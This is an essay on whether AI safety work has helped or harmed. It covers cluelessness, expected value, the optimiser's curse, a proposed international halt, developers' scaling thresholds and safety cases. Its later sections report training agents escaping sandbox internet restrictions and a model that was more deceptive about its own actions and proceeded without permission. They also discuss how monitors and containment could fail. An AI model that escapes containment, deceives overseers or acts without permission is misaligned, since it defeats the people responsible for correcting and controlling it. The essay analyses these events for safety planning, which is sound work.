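The 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, which one of its researchers summarised under Ngo's essay, offers some evidence that making AI safer is hard to separate from speeding it up. It found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were strongly correlated with general capabilities, so a larger model would tend to score better on them even without any safety research. A rising score on those benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that safety has improved relative to capabilities, though the correlation does not show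 that safety research caused the progress in capabilities.

Marks accepts that alignment research will almost inevitably make AI more profitable, because many faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. He thinks the benefits may still outweigh this. AI systems could already do a good deal of damage but mostly don't, their written reasoning is often readable, and they can help investigate their own failures. Marks works for one of the companies concerned, but he says he would change careers if someone showed that earlier work like his had made things worse. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck.

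Another commenter doubted that safety researchers needed to work on faults that customers notice, because companies would have to fix those anyway. On this view, solving them early only makes the next generation of models arrive sooner, which leaves fewer years to work on the faults that nobody is paid to fix. A critic replied that a company that wants to fix a fault won't necessarily delay a release until it has. Early work on a visible fault could therefore still matter if the company would otherwise release the product with a poor fix.

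### What would have happened otherwise?

The most common defence is that other people would have built the same systems. Researchers at Google, with no particular safety strategy, published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. By 2021 Google also had a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released to the public. Even Ngo rejects Hao's view that only OpenAI could have produced such large language models, because computing power was becoming cheaper for everyone. Chatbots would very likely exist today even if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

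It is much less clear when they would have arrived and who would have built them. Google's restraint with LaMDA suggests that having the technology was not enough to start a race. DeepMind's leaders had favoured other routes to AGI, such as training agents in virtual worlds. According to *What just happened?*, the company made a serious effort to build large language models only after Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, joined from OpenAI. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

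In 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had a chatbot, and people who cared about alignment had helped to build all three. Each group could say that its own restraint would achieve little because the others would go ahead. That may have been true of each group separately, but together they may still have made a difference. Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot, and ChatGPT came out a few months later anyway, which fits the claim that one group's restraint achieves little. But it is weak evidence about what would have happened if all three had waited.

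A commenter who thought the effect was modest guessed that the safety community had accelerated AI by two to four years at most. No calculation supports the guess, and no experiment could check it. Researchers can compare a model trained with RLHF to one trained without it, but they can't rerun the AI industry's history to see what would have happened if Irving had stayed at OpenAI or Open Philanthropy had kept its $30 million.

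Insiders' records help a little, but they are easy to misread. Ngo had worked at OpenAI and knew many of the people involved, yet he wrongly criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which helped persuade other researchers that larger models would keep improving. He withdrew the criticism after commenters pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

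The record is also skewed toward people who acted, because decisions to hold back are rarely documented. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, says that at a retreat in early 2023 his colleagues discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, including letting them write out their reasoning. They published none of these ideas and went back to theory. Afterwards the group struggled to keep staff and raise money. Its members can't show that withholding the ideas slowed anyone down, and other developers soon found similar methods.

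Statements made before the results are known are more useful than later recollections. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that its grant to OpenAI would be worthwhile mainly for the influence it would gain over the organization, so outsiders can at least ask whether it gained any. Few of the people behind the other decisions published what they would count as failure.

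## How should one choose between actions that might help or harm?

Nobody can say with confidence whether founding OpenAI or developing RLHF made AI safer, but people still have to decide what to fund, build and publish. The standard method is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a foundation is considering a grant to a new AI safety project. The project is worth +100 units if it helps and −100 if it backfires, perhaps by intensifying a race between companies. If it has a 55% chance of helping, its expected value is 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = +10. The foundation should then fund it, if making no grant is worth zero.

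Now suppose nobody can defend the figure of 55%. The foundation's advisers have arguments for probabilities from 40% to 60%, and no good reason to settle on any one of them. The grant is worth −20 at 40% and +20 at 60%. The foundation can get an answer only by picking a number, and a slightly different number would reverse that answer.

### Sign uncertainty

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's overall effect is good or bad. The foundation faces it in both versions of the example, but it blocks the decision only in the second. In the first, the grant could easily do harm but is still worth making, because even a 51% chance of helping gives an expected value of +2, or +2,000 if the stakes are a thousand times larger.

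Karnofsky, who has funded AI safety work for a decade, thinks his own odds of doing more good than harm are "worse than 51/49". He expects people to overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and expects the odds to move closer to even as they learn of more considerations. He still considers AI safety a great cause, but accepts that his total effect may be negative. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), an essay co-written by Luc Brinkman of Lens Academy, paraphrases this as a 49% chance that he is making things worse, which is more exact than the remarks it quotes. The essay also reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down in 2025 as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, for similar reasons.

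A track record could hardly confirm such a small advantage. Distinguishing a 51% success rate from a 50% one with 95% confidence would require the results of roughly 10,000 independent projects, and people in AI safety still disagree about how single projects turned out. Brinkman's essay describes a "hidden failure", in which a project has users, citations and funding but does no good, or does harm, and nobody working on it notices.

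### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers have also encountered this problem outside AI. In 2000 James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, which eventually leads to the birth of Hitler. Any action may have enormous effects that nobody can foresee, so Lenman doubted that consequences could be the basis of morality.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), answered that many of these cases pose no problem. Helping a stranger across the road might change who is born centuries later, but helping is no more likely than walking past to produce a future tyrant. When there is no reason to expect the unseen effects to favour either choice, a person can treat them as cancelling out and decide on the foreseeable ones. She called such cases simple cluelessness.

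Complex cluelessness arises when people have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. A charity that protects children from malaria also affects population and economic growth, which could plausibly have good or bad long-run results. Nothing suggests that these effects cancel out, so ignoring them is hard to justify. Similarly, a new AI laboratory may produce safety research, but it may also attract money and provoke rivals. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness doesn't hold, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believed.

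Being clueless about two options is different from finding them equally good. Suppose a donor adds a guaranteed benefit of 5 to the foundation's grant. If the grant had been exactly as good as doing nothing, the extra 5 would make it better. But the grant's value ranged from −20 to +20 and now ranges from −15 to +25, so the foundation still cannot tell whether making the grant is better than doing nothing.

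One project can be better than another even when their ranges of possible value overlap. If a second project does the same work as the first but wastes 5 on administration, its value runs from −25 to +15 instead of −20 to +20. The ranges mostly overlap, but the first project is better by 5 at every probability. People who can't tell whether an AI safety project is good may still be able to tell that one version of it is better than another.

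### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far the foundation has at least known what could happen. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also titled *Cluelessness*, starts from the fact that people are unaware of many consequences, or have only a vague idea of them. He is concerned with impartial altruism, which means caring about everyone an action affects, however distant in space or time. His argument has three premises:

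1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person must in some sense expect that an ideally informed and rational version of themselves would find its total consequences better.
2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they can't say which way that ideal judgement would go. Assigning exact values anyway, or going with a best guess, would be arbitrary.
3. People's understanding of their effects on the whole future is that coarse.

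He concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. But people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, so he does not conclude that nothing matters.

DiGiovanni applies the argument to research on AI control, which tries to prevent a model from doing damage even if it has bad goals. In one set of what he calls wild guesses, the research makes permanent rule by a rogue AI two percentage points less likely and rule by benevolent humans one point more likely, while nearly all the rest of the probability goes to outcomes worth zero. He values the future under the rogue AI at 0.7. The research then has a value of +0.0058 if the future under benevolent humans is worth 2, but −0.0122 if that future is worth only 0.2.

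The negative result depends on the assumption that rogue AI would produce a future three and a half times as good as benevolent humans would, which most people would reject. In another of his comparisons, which is harder to dismiss, the research may lower the chance of a rogue takeover by half a percentage point, or raise it by the same amount by making companies complacent or speeding up AI. Under his other assumptions, the total changes from +0.0005 to −0.0045. The results of earlier safety work make such side effects quite believable.

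He also relies on the observation that people who try to do good on a large scale keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier judgement. For example, someone who persuades people to give up beef may find that they eat chicken instead, which means many more animals suffer. If such discoveries have been common, the next one may reverse today's judgement too.

West, in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), draws a different lesson from an argument of this kind. He had all the relevant facts but had not combined them. If unawareness is mostly unfinished thinking, more thinking can reduce it. The early objections to OpenAI's openness fit this description, because people had imagined the problem but found it hard to judge how much it mattered. DiGiovanni replies that knowing about a danger in general terms is not enough if nobody has worked out how it would happen.

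### Replies to the argument

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that the best actions are usually those that do most for the far future. They see unawareness as no more fundamental an obstacle than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. They also doubt that a reasonable range of probabilities would be wide enough to undermine their case. They think any reasonable estimate would have work on AI risk saving more than 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves had earlier defended longtermism against the charge of cluelessness in an interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020).

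DiGiovanni replies that people facing ordinary uncertainty can describe the outcomes they are weighing, but nobody can describe an outcome they are unaware of. He also thinks Greaves and MacAskill understate how often such work might backfire. On this second point, his argument is stronger than theirs. Using a range that contains only positive values means assuming that the project will not do more harm than good, and people dispute that about several past projects.

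Unknown consequences don't necessarily cancel out just because we don't know whether they are good or bad, though MacAskill has suggested that they should. Someone who thinks of a new way a project could fail also learns something about how many others they may have missed, and there's no reason for that information to be exactly neutral.

Ngo objects that unawareness also exists in ordinary life, where nobody thinks it makes decisions impossible. A person eating a sandwich can't list everything that might go wrong. DiGiovanni accepts that decisions about the far future differ from ordinary ones in degree. People understand food well, and any reasonable way of filling in the missing details about a sandwich gives the same answer about whether to eat it, but he thinks the answer about the far future changes with the details.

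Others point out that people have to choose something, and that doing nothing is a choice too. The example simplified this by giving "no grant" a value of zero. If the foundation refuses, the project's staff may take jobs at a company racing to build AI, or a less careful donor may fund the project instead. The effects of refusing are also uncertain, so cluelessness does not favor inaction. DiGiovanni agrees, but says that having to choose is not a reason to choose one option over the other.

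A reader then asked why anyone should care about cluelessness, since people might as well carry on with their plans if it never makes another action look better. That would be sensible if expected consequences were a person's only guide. But most people have other reasons for acting as well, and their current plan may be one that suits their career.

The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (17 to 23 August 2026) was about DiGiovanni's argument and included a prize competition. Elliott Thornley's entry tried to show that even someone who accepts wide ranges of probability can justify some preferences. Suppose one of two policies is worth +100 and the other −100, and the chance that the first is the good one is between 40% and 60%. A third policy is certain to lose 10. Neither of the first two is better than the third at every probability in that range, because each could have an expected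 value as low as −20. But flipping a coin to choose between them has an expected value of zero whatever the probability, so it is always 10 better than the third policy, which can therefore be ruled out.

This seems right, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the first two. One of the judges gave the example of staying at a relatively responsible AI company. Staying might be the best choice under one set of probabilities and terrible under another that would favour leaving to campaign for a pause.

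Magnus Vinding argued against the rule that one option counts as better only if it is better at every probability in the range. Under that rule, a project worth between −5 and +35 gets the same verdict as one worth between −19 and +21, although the first looks much more promising. He proposed a graded comparison. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, which has a value of zero, the first project scores 15/20, or 0.75, and the second 1/20, or 0.05. A judge objected that the ends of such ranges are themselves hopelessly vague. That is a problem for exact scores, but a foundation could still notice that most of its plausible estimates favour one project.

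Another prize-winning essay defended bracketing, which means basing a decision only on the consequences one isn't clueless about. In the version it favoured, one asks whether an action is better or worse for each person and ignores the people for whom nobody can tell. DiGiovanni, a judge for the prize, doubted that this would give clear advice, since a donation to a malaria charity will be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

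Aldred reported in *Results* (2026) that the competition drew 76 essays. The judges, who were DiGiovanni, Clifton and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, said that none had significantly changed their minds, and they withheld the largest prize, of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was judging replies to his own argument, so the result is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

His conclusion is about effects on everyone, everywhere, for all time. Many people who work on AI safety want to answer a narrower question, such as whether a project makes a catastrophe in the next 20 years more or less likely. That question has also proved hard, but they have better evidence about it, and Karnofsky thinks that odds of 60/40 may be reasonable for aims of limited scope.

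### The optimiser's curse

A foundation that compares many projects will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated, because the top-ranked project usually owes its place partly to merit and partly to errors in its favour. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. It can happen even if every estimate is honest and the errors average out to zero.

Suppose there are ten plans with an average true value of zero. The true values have a standard deviation of 1, a measure of their spread around the average, and so do the errors in the estimates. If both follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 2.2, but the true value of that plan will average about 1.1, so planners who choose it should expect about half the value they estimated. Less accurate estimates make the chosen plan look better but lower its average true value. If the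 errors have a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will average about 4.9 and that plan's true value about 0.5.

Considering more plans increases the disappointment. With 100 plans and errors of 3, the highest estimate averages about 7.9, while that plan's true value averages about 0.8. Considering ten times as many plans has raised the chosen plan's true value by 0.3 and its estimated value by 3.

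In these examples, the chosen plan is still better than average. But suppose the average plan does some harm, with a true value of −1. With ten plans and errors of 3, the highest estimate will average about +3.9, but the plan it belongs to will be worth about −0.5 on average. People could therefore examine all ten plans carefully, choose the one with the highest estimate, and still make things worse on average.

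The correction moves each estimate towards the average, and moves less reliable estimates further. When the average is zero, an estimate with errors of 1 is divided by two, and an estimate with errors of 3 is divided by ten. This can change which plan ranks higher. A modest plan with an estimate of 3 and errors of 1 is worth 1.5 after correction, while an ambitious plan with an estimate of 6 and errors of 3 is worth 0.6.

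To make the correction, planners need to know how large the errors usually are and how good the average plan is. People learn this in fields where they can compare many old forecasts with results. AI safety has few results to compare, so planners also have to guess the size of the correction. They can at least be more suspicious of a plan whose estimate is very high and based on a long argument, since a long argument has more steps that could be wrong.

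A similar problem arises when several groups can each act alone. Suppose ten laboratories have discovered a dangerous method, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though each laboratory is usually right. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. A laboratory that alone favours publishing should take the others' reluctance as evidence that it is wrong.

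### Finding out first

Before making the grant, the foundation could try to learn whether the project will help. In the first version of the example, the project has a 55% chance of success and an expected value of +10. A perfect test would let the foundation fund the project only if it was going to help. This would raise the expected value to 0.55 × 100 = 55, a gain of 45.

A test that is right 70% of the time, whether the project is good or bad, is worth less. The foundation would fund a good project with probability 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385 and a bad one with probability 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. The expected value is 38.5 − 13.5 = 25, so this test adds 15. A test that is right only 55% of the time adds nothing, because even after an unfavourable result the grant would look no worse than doing nothing, and the foundation would have no reason to change its decision.

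The 70% test also helps when nobody knows the probability of success. If that probability is 40%, following the test is worth 28 − 18 = +10, and if it is 60%, 42 − 12 = +30. The foundation could not decide whether to fund the project outright, but funding it only after a favourable test is better than doing nothing at any probability between 40% and 60%.

This reasoning depends on knowing how accurate the test is. If its true accuracy could be as low as 50% and the chance of success as low as 40%, following the test might be worth −10, and there is again no clear verdict. A test of unknown quality can even increase uncertainty. Suppose a project has exactly a 50% chance of success, and the foundation gets a favourable report from a source that might be right anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. The chance of success could now be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Safety tests can have the same problem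 when models behave differently under observation.

The information also has to arrive before the irreversible step. Investors' reactions to ChatGPT, learned in 2023, could not inform the decision to release it in 2022. But if the foundation would lose more than 15 by delaying, it should not wait for the 70% test.

*Beyond Intervention and Inaction*, a forum essay drafted with an AI model's help, argues that we can avoid DiGiovanni's conclusion by learning from small, reversible experiments on AI systems. It claims that these experiments can at worst waste money and time, while doing nothing is certain to provide no feedback. Neither claim is quite true, because research on how models behave has repeatedly helped companies build better ones, and someone who does no experiments can still learn from other people's. DiGiovanni doubts that even quiet research is clearly good, since it may lead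 the researcher towards a worse plan later. That worry seems exaggerated for a week spent checking a proposal, but much less so for a research programme that trains more capable models in order to study them.

### Keeping the option to stop

When people can't find out enough in advance, they can prefer actions they can undo. Suppose the foundation funds the project in stages and can stop if it starts to do harm. This limits the loss from a bad project to 20. With a 40% chance of success, the grant is worth 40 − 12 = +28, and with a 60% chance it is worth 60 − 8 = +52. Because the grant is worth making at both ends of the range, the foundation no longer needs to know where in the range the probability lies.

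The improvement disappears if people do not notice the harm. If they catch only a quarter of bad projects in time, the average loss from a bad project is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 100 = 80. At a 40% chance of success, the grant is then worth 40 − 48 = −8. Paying in stages protects the foundation only to the extent that it can recognise failure, which is probably difficult, given the long disputes over past projects.

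People also confuse undoing an action with undoing its effects. A company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, but its rivals will still know how popular it was. Similarly, a published method can't be made secret again. An organisation's founders may keep the legal right to close it but find, as OpenAI's board did, that staff and investors won't let them use their powers. A funder who wants a reversible grant would have to ask who would object to stopping and whether they could prevent it.

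Some useful actions work only because they are hard to reverse. If countries could leave a treaty limiting AI without notice or penalty, none of them could rely on the others to stay in it. Waiting can also be hard to reverse. A government that postpones regulation can try to pass it later, but by then the industry may be powerful enough to block it, or the systems the government wanted to regulate may be freely available.

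### Plans that do tolerably in many cases

Another approach is to choose a plan that does reasonably well under several views of the world instead of looking for the best one. The table gives invented values for three plans.

| Plan | Alignment is easy | Alignment needs much more time | Rivals ignore the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI quickly | +60 | −100 | +30 |
| Campaign for a halt | −20 | +80 | −40 |
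| Improve the reporting of AI incidents | +10 | +20 | +10 |

Reporting incidents is never the best plan, but it is the only one that does no harm in any column. It also has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved in the same circumstances. The largest gap is 60 for reporting, 80 for a halt and 180 for building quickly. Someone who has no idea how likely each column is could reasonably choose reporting.

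The answer depends on which columns people include. Suppose a fourth column covers the case where companies cite their good reporting as proof that they are safe and then take more risks, and the plan is worth −50 there. The plan's worst result is now worse than the halt's, provided the halt does no worse than −40 in that column. A plan can look robust because people left out the circumstances in which it fails, either to favour the plan or because they didn't think of them.

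A plan that is tolerable in every scenario may be too weak in the ones that matter most. If disaster is nearly certain without drastic action, as Yudkowsky believes, better incident reports may document failures without preventing the disaster. Preferring robust plans makes most sense for people who think that the danger is serious but uncertain and that there will be time to do more.

Karnofsky gives individuals simpler advice. They should find several careers that each seem like they could be the best, then choose the one that suits them and that they have the energy to do well. This avoids spending years on comparisons that nobody can settle. But the advice assumes the options are equally likely to do harm, and a job at a leading AI company may suit people partly because of the salary and prestige.

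### Following rules

All these methods still require some forecast of consequences. Ngo and others would rather people follow rules such as being honest and not building what they think is dangerous. Thorstad and Mogensen have suggested that people who are clueless about the effects of their actions may do better by using simple rules of thumb than by trying to calculate total value.

A person may follow such a rule for two different reasons. They may think that lying is wrong whatever its effects, in which case cluelessness about effects doesn't matter. Or they may think that honesty usually leads to better results than trying to work out when a lie would help. The second reason is about consequences, so it needs evidence. DiGiovanni argues that someone who relies on any rule of thumb has to explain why it should lead to better results in the case at hand.

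In a separate exchange, Ngo defended instincts such as honesty, arguing that some process must have shaped them to help people cooperate. DiGiovanni answered that helping a small group cooperate is very different from improving the far future. He is right that we can't learn much about the next million years from the history of honesty among humans. But many of the immediate problems in AI are about cooperation between fairly small groups, such as whether rival companies believe each other's promises. The ordinary evidence for honesty is relevant to those problems, and a laboratory that deceives people for a good cause will find it harder to make an agreement with them later.

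Rules also protect people from being misled by their own arguments. A researcher who decides each case separately can nearly always find a reason why this project is an exception, and the optimiser's curse means that the most persuasive reason will often be mistaken. A firm rule prevents some good actions too, but researchers who follow it don't have to judge every exception correctly.

The rule against building what one thinks is dangerous works poorly if only worried people follow it, because the builders will then be those who worry least. OpenAI's founders used roughly this argument for starting a laboratory. The rule works much better if most of the groups able to build the technology follow it, so someone considering the rule has to judge what others will do, unless they think that taking part in a reckless project is wrong in itself.

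People can also choose convenient rules. Someone with a job offer from an AI company may favor "work where the important decisions are made" over "never help a dangerous company", which is easier to follow for someone without one. Rules also conflict, so a scientist can cite openness to justify publishing a discovery or caution to justify keeping it secret. If people pick a rule after they know what they want to do, it provides no more protection than a biased forecast.

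They can make this harder by writing the rule down before they know what they will have to give up, saying what would count as breaking it, and letting someone with no stake in the project judge. It is a good sign if the rule has already stopped them from doing something they wanted to do, as when Yudkowsky decided not to write code and Kulveit's group withheld its ideas. These sacrifices are evidence that they were sincere, but they don't show that the rule did any good.

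## How do present plans deal with what is not known?

One researcher can use a firm rule to decide what to refuse, but governments and AI companies need plans that cover many people and years of work on systems nobody understands well. In December 2026 the main candidates were an international halt, development in steps with thresholds, safety cases, and more research before the decisive step. These can be combined, and AI companies already combine the last three. A plan is workable if it specifies what someone should do, existing actors can carry it out and see early when it is failing, and it leaves room to recover.

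### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI staff have written an unusually detailed proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely, which could take decades.

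The main limit is on the amount of computation used to train a model. Training runs of more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) specifies that American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give it on site. By 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, so the limit is well below what the industry already does. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

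Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to move it to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24, so an owner who stayed below the chip limit could not easily break the training limit. Governments would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

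Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, although they think this is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^24 in a little over four years, which is under the limit. Progress can also be sudden. For example, the transformer alone cut the requirement about sevenfold. Inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance with the ban, which is feasible because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

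The halt might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to build it. A country could withdraw earlier with 12 months' notice, and the other countries could use that time to try to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

The proposal passes the first test, since it sets out in great detail what governments should do. It fails the second for now. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will still did not exist. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China would gain a couple of years, or longer if the two countries could restrain everyone else. MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller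 steps, such as secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

Nobody has tried a halt, so its effects are uncertain too. Governments might move AI work into secret military sites, and officials could misuse their new surveillance powers over researchers. As a last resort, the treaty would let countries attack facilities where others were building superintelligence, and an attack on a nuclear power could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

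Supporters reply that a government that halts too early can start again, while one that builds a misaligned superintelligence may never get the chance to correct its mistake. This is a good argument for stopping the training runs, but it doesn't cover everything done to enforce the stop, because nobody can undo a war. Restarting later also wouldn't help people who died waiting for a medicine that AI would have discovered.

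The chance to recover also depends on noticing a violation in time. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using existing AI. They acknowledge that a country might therefore be able to break the treaty and build superintelligence quickly. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but the treaty would be even harder to agree on.

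The case for a halt still rests on a first-principles claim that superintelligence built with present methods would be too dangerous to attempt. Scher and colleagues do not fully defend this claim, but they say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. That depends on how much a halt would lower that chance and how risky it would be to enforce. Their conditions for ending the halt show what would change their minds about the danger, although people could argue for years about whether the required expert agreement had been reached.

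Governments could test the enforcement of a halt much sooner. The United States and China could each hide a few groups of chips and let the other's inspectors look for them. If the inspectors kept missing the chips, supporters should abandon this form of halt, however dangerous they think superintelligence is.

### Thresholds and the pledge to pause

Several leading developers have promised to watch for danger while they keep building. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how these promises usually work. A company tests its models for dangerous abilities during training, before release and afterwards. The company also states when it would halt development because its safeguards were not good enough.

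Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of protection modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and Anthropic said it would pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. It would test a model each time "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set its warning line so that effective compute would have to grow at least sixfold beyond it before a model became dangerous. Testing at every fourfold increase would then put at least one test between the warning line and the danger.

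The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure how far models are from an ability that none has yet shown. Anthropic could at least respond to uncertainty with more caution. In May 2025 it had not established that Claude Opus 4 would help people make chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it applied its third level of protection to the model.

Anthropic's revised policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier pledge to pause. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead publish plans for its safety work and reports on the risks.

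The usual defence is that a careful company that stops alone merely gives the lead to less careful ones, but this is another forecast about rivals that is hard to check. The change also makes it harder to recover from mistakes. The revised policy no longer commits Anthropic to stopping in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Both thresholds came under pressure in the summer of 2026.

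OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures by a model the company had trained for long tasks. The failures appeared during limited use by staff, and the existing tests had not covered them. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and then restored limited access.

After the attack on Hugging Face, evidence emerged that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. The company had also extended its automatic monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of whatever was monitored.

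OpenAI resumed the large run on 28 August. About three weeks later, an agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It then cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

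The cancelled release is the best evidence for this approach, because tests found a fault before the public got the model and OpenAI acted on the result. The pauses also show that OpenAI will accept some delay and expense. But agents had escaped before OpenAI began two of the pauses. OpenAI's main thresholds measured what models could do, while the incidents also depended on what the models were inclined to do and on gaps in the barriers around them. OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume in August, and another agent escaped within a month.

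Rivals' reactions are harder to interpret. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic should hold back its next large models in return. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new advanced models by six weeks, but said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents. If companies regularly responded to one another's pauses by pausing too, they would have less reason to fear pausing alone, but a single delay with a different stated reason is weak evidence that they will.

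By 1 December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. This too is reasoning from first principles, and it comes from a company that learns mainly by building. The leaders left open who would enforce the limits.

They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores mean better predictions. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity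 alone.

All these policies do well on the first two tests, since companies already follow them. They do less well on early warning, because they rely on tests to reveal a dangerous ability before a model can use it to do irreversible harm. Supporters should abandon the approach if a model does grave damage with an ability that recent tests had rated as safe, or if companies cross their own thresholds and carry on without the promised safeguards. The failures OpenAI reported in July were a milder warning. Its tests had missed them, but staff caught them while few people were using the model.

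### Safety cases

A company that strengthens its safeguards at a threshold still has to judge whether they are strong enough. In other dangerous industries, engineers set out that judgement in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use such arguments to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

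In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens when staff or customers use the model.

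Some of the recommendations are based on what agents did in July. Developers should store records where nobody can alter them, and hide a model's written reasoning from automated scorers, as OpenAI already tries to do. Developers should also use models to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments where agents work, and fix the gaps they find.

A safety case for training would need at least the following premises. Developers can test part of each one.

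| Premise | What developers can test now | What still rests on theory |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't escape its sandbox | Whether present models find a way out when told to look for one | Whether a more capable model would find another |
| Monitors will notice misconduct | What share of staged violations they catch | Whether future models will still reveal their intentions |
| The model seldom attempts misconduct | How it behaves in tests, including some based on past incidents | Whether it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
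| Staff will stop a bad run in time | How quickly they respond to a surprise drill | Whether future harm will happen slowly enough |
| The list of dangers is complete | Whether it covers all known incidents | Whether it omits something nobody has thought of |

Even the parts that developers can test involve difficult choices. If agents take ten million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff will receive 100 false alarms a day. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, so 100 such alerts could take up to 50 hours to check. After a few weeks, staff may start dismissing alarms without looking carefully. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real violations.

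OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that it relied heavily on containment during training because it could not yet fully rely on alignment. It now thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. This is sensible for present models, because people can test whether a barrier holds more easily than they can test a model's motives. But containment would become the hardest premise to defend in a safety case for a superintelligence, which might find escape routes that neither people nor weaker models had imagined.

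Safety cases can also fail in industries with much better theories. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people responsible had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe.

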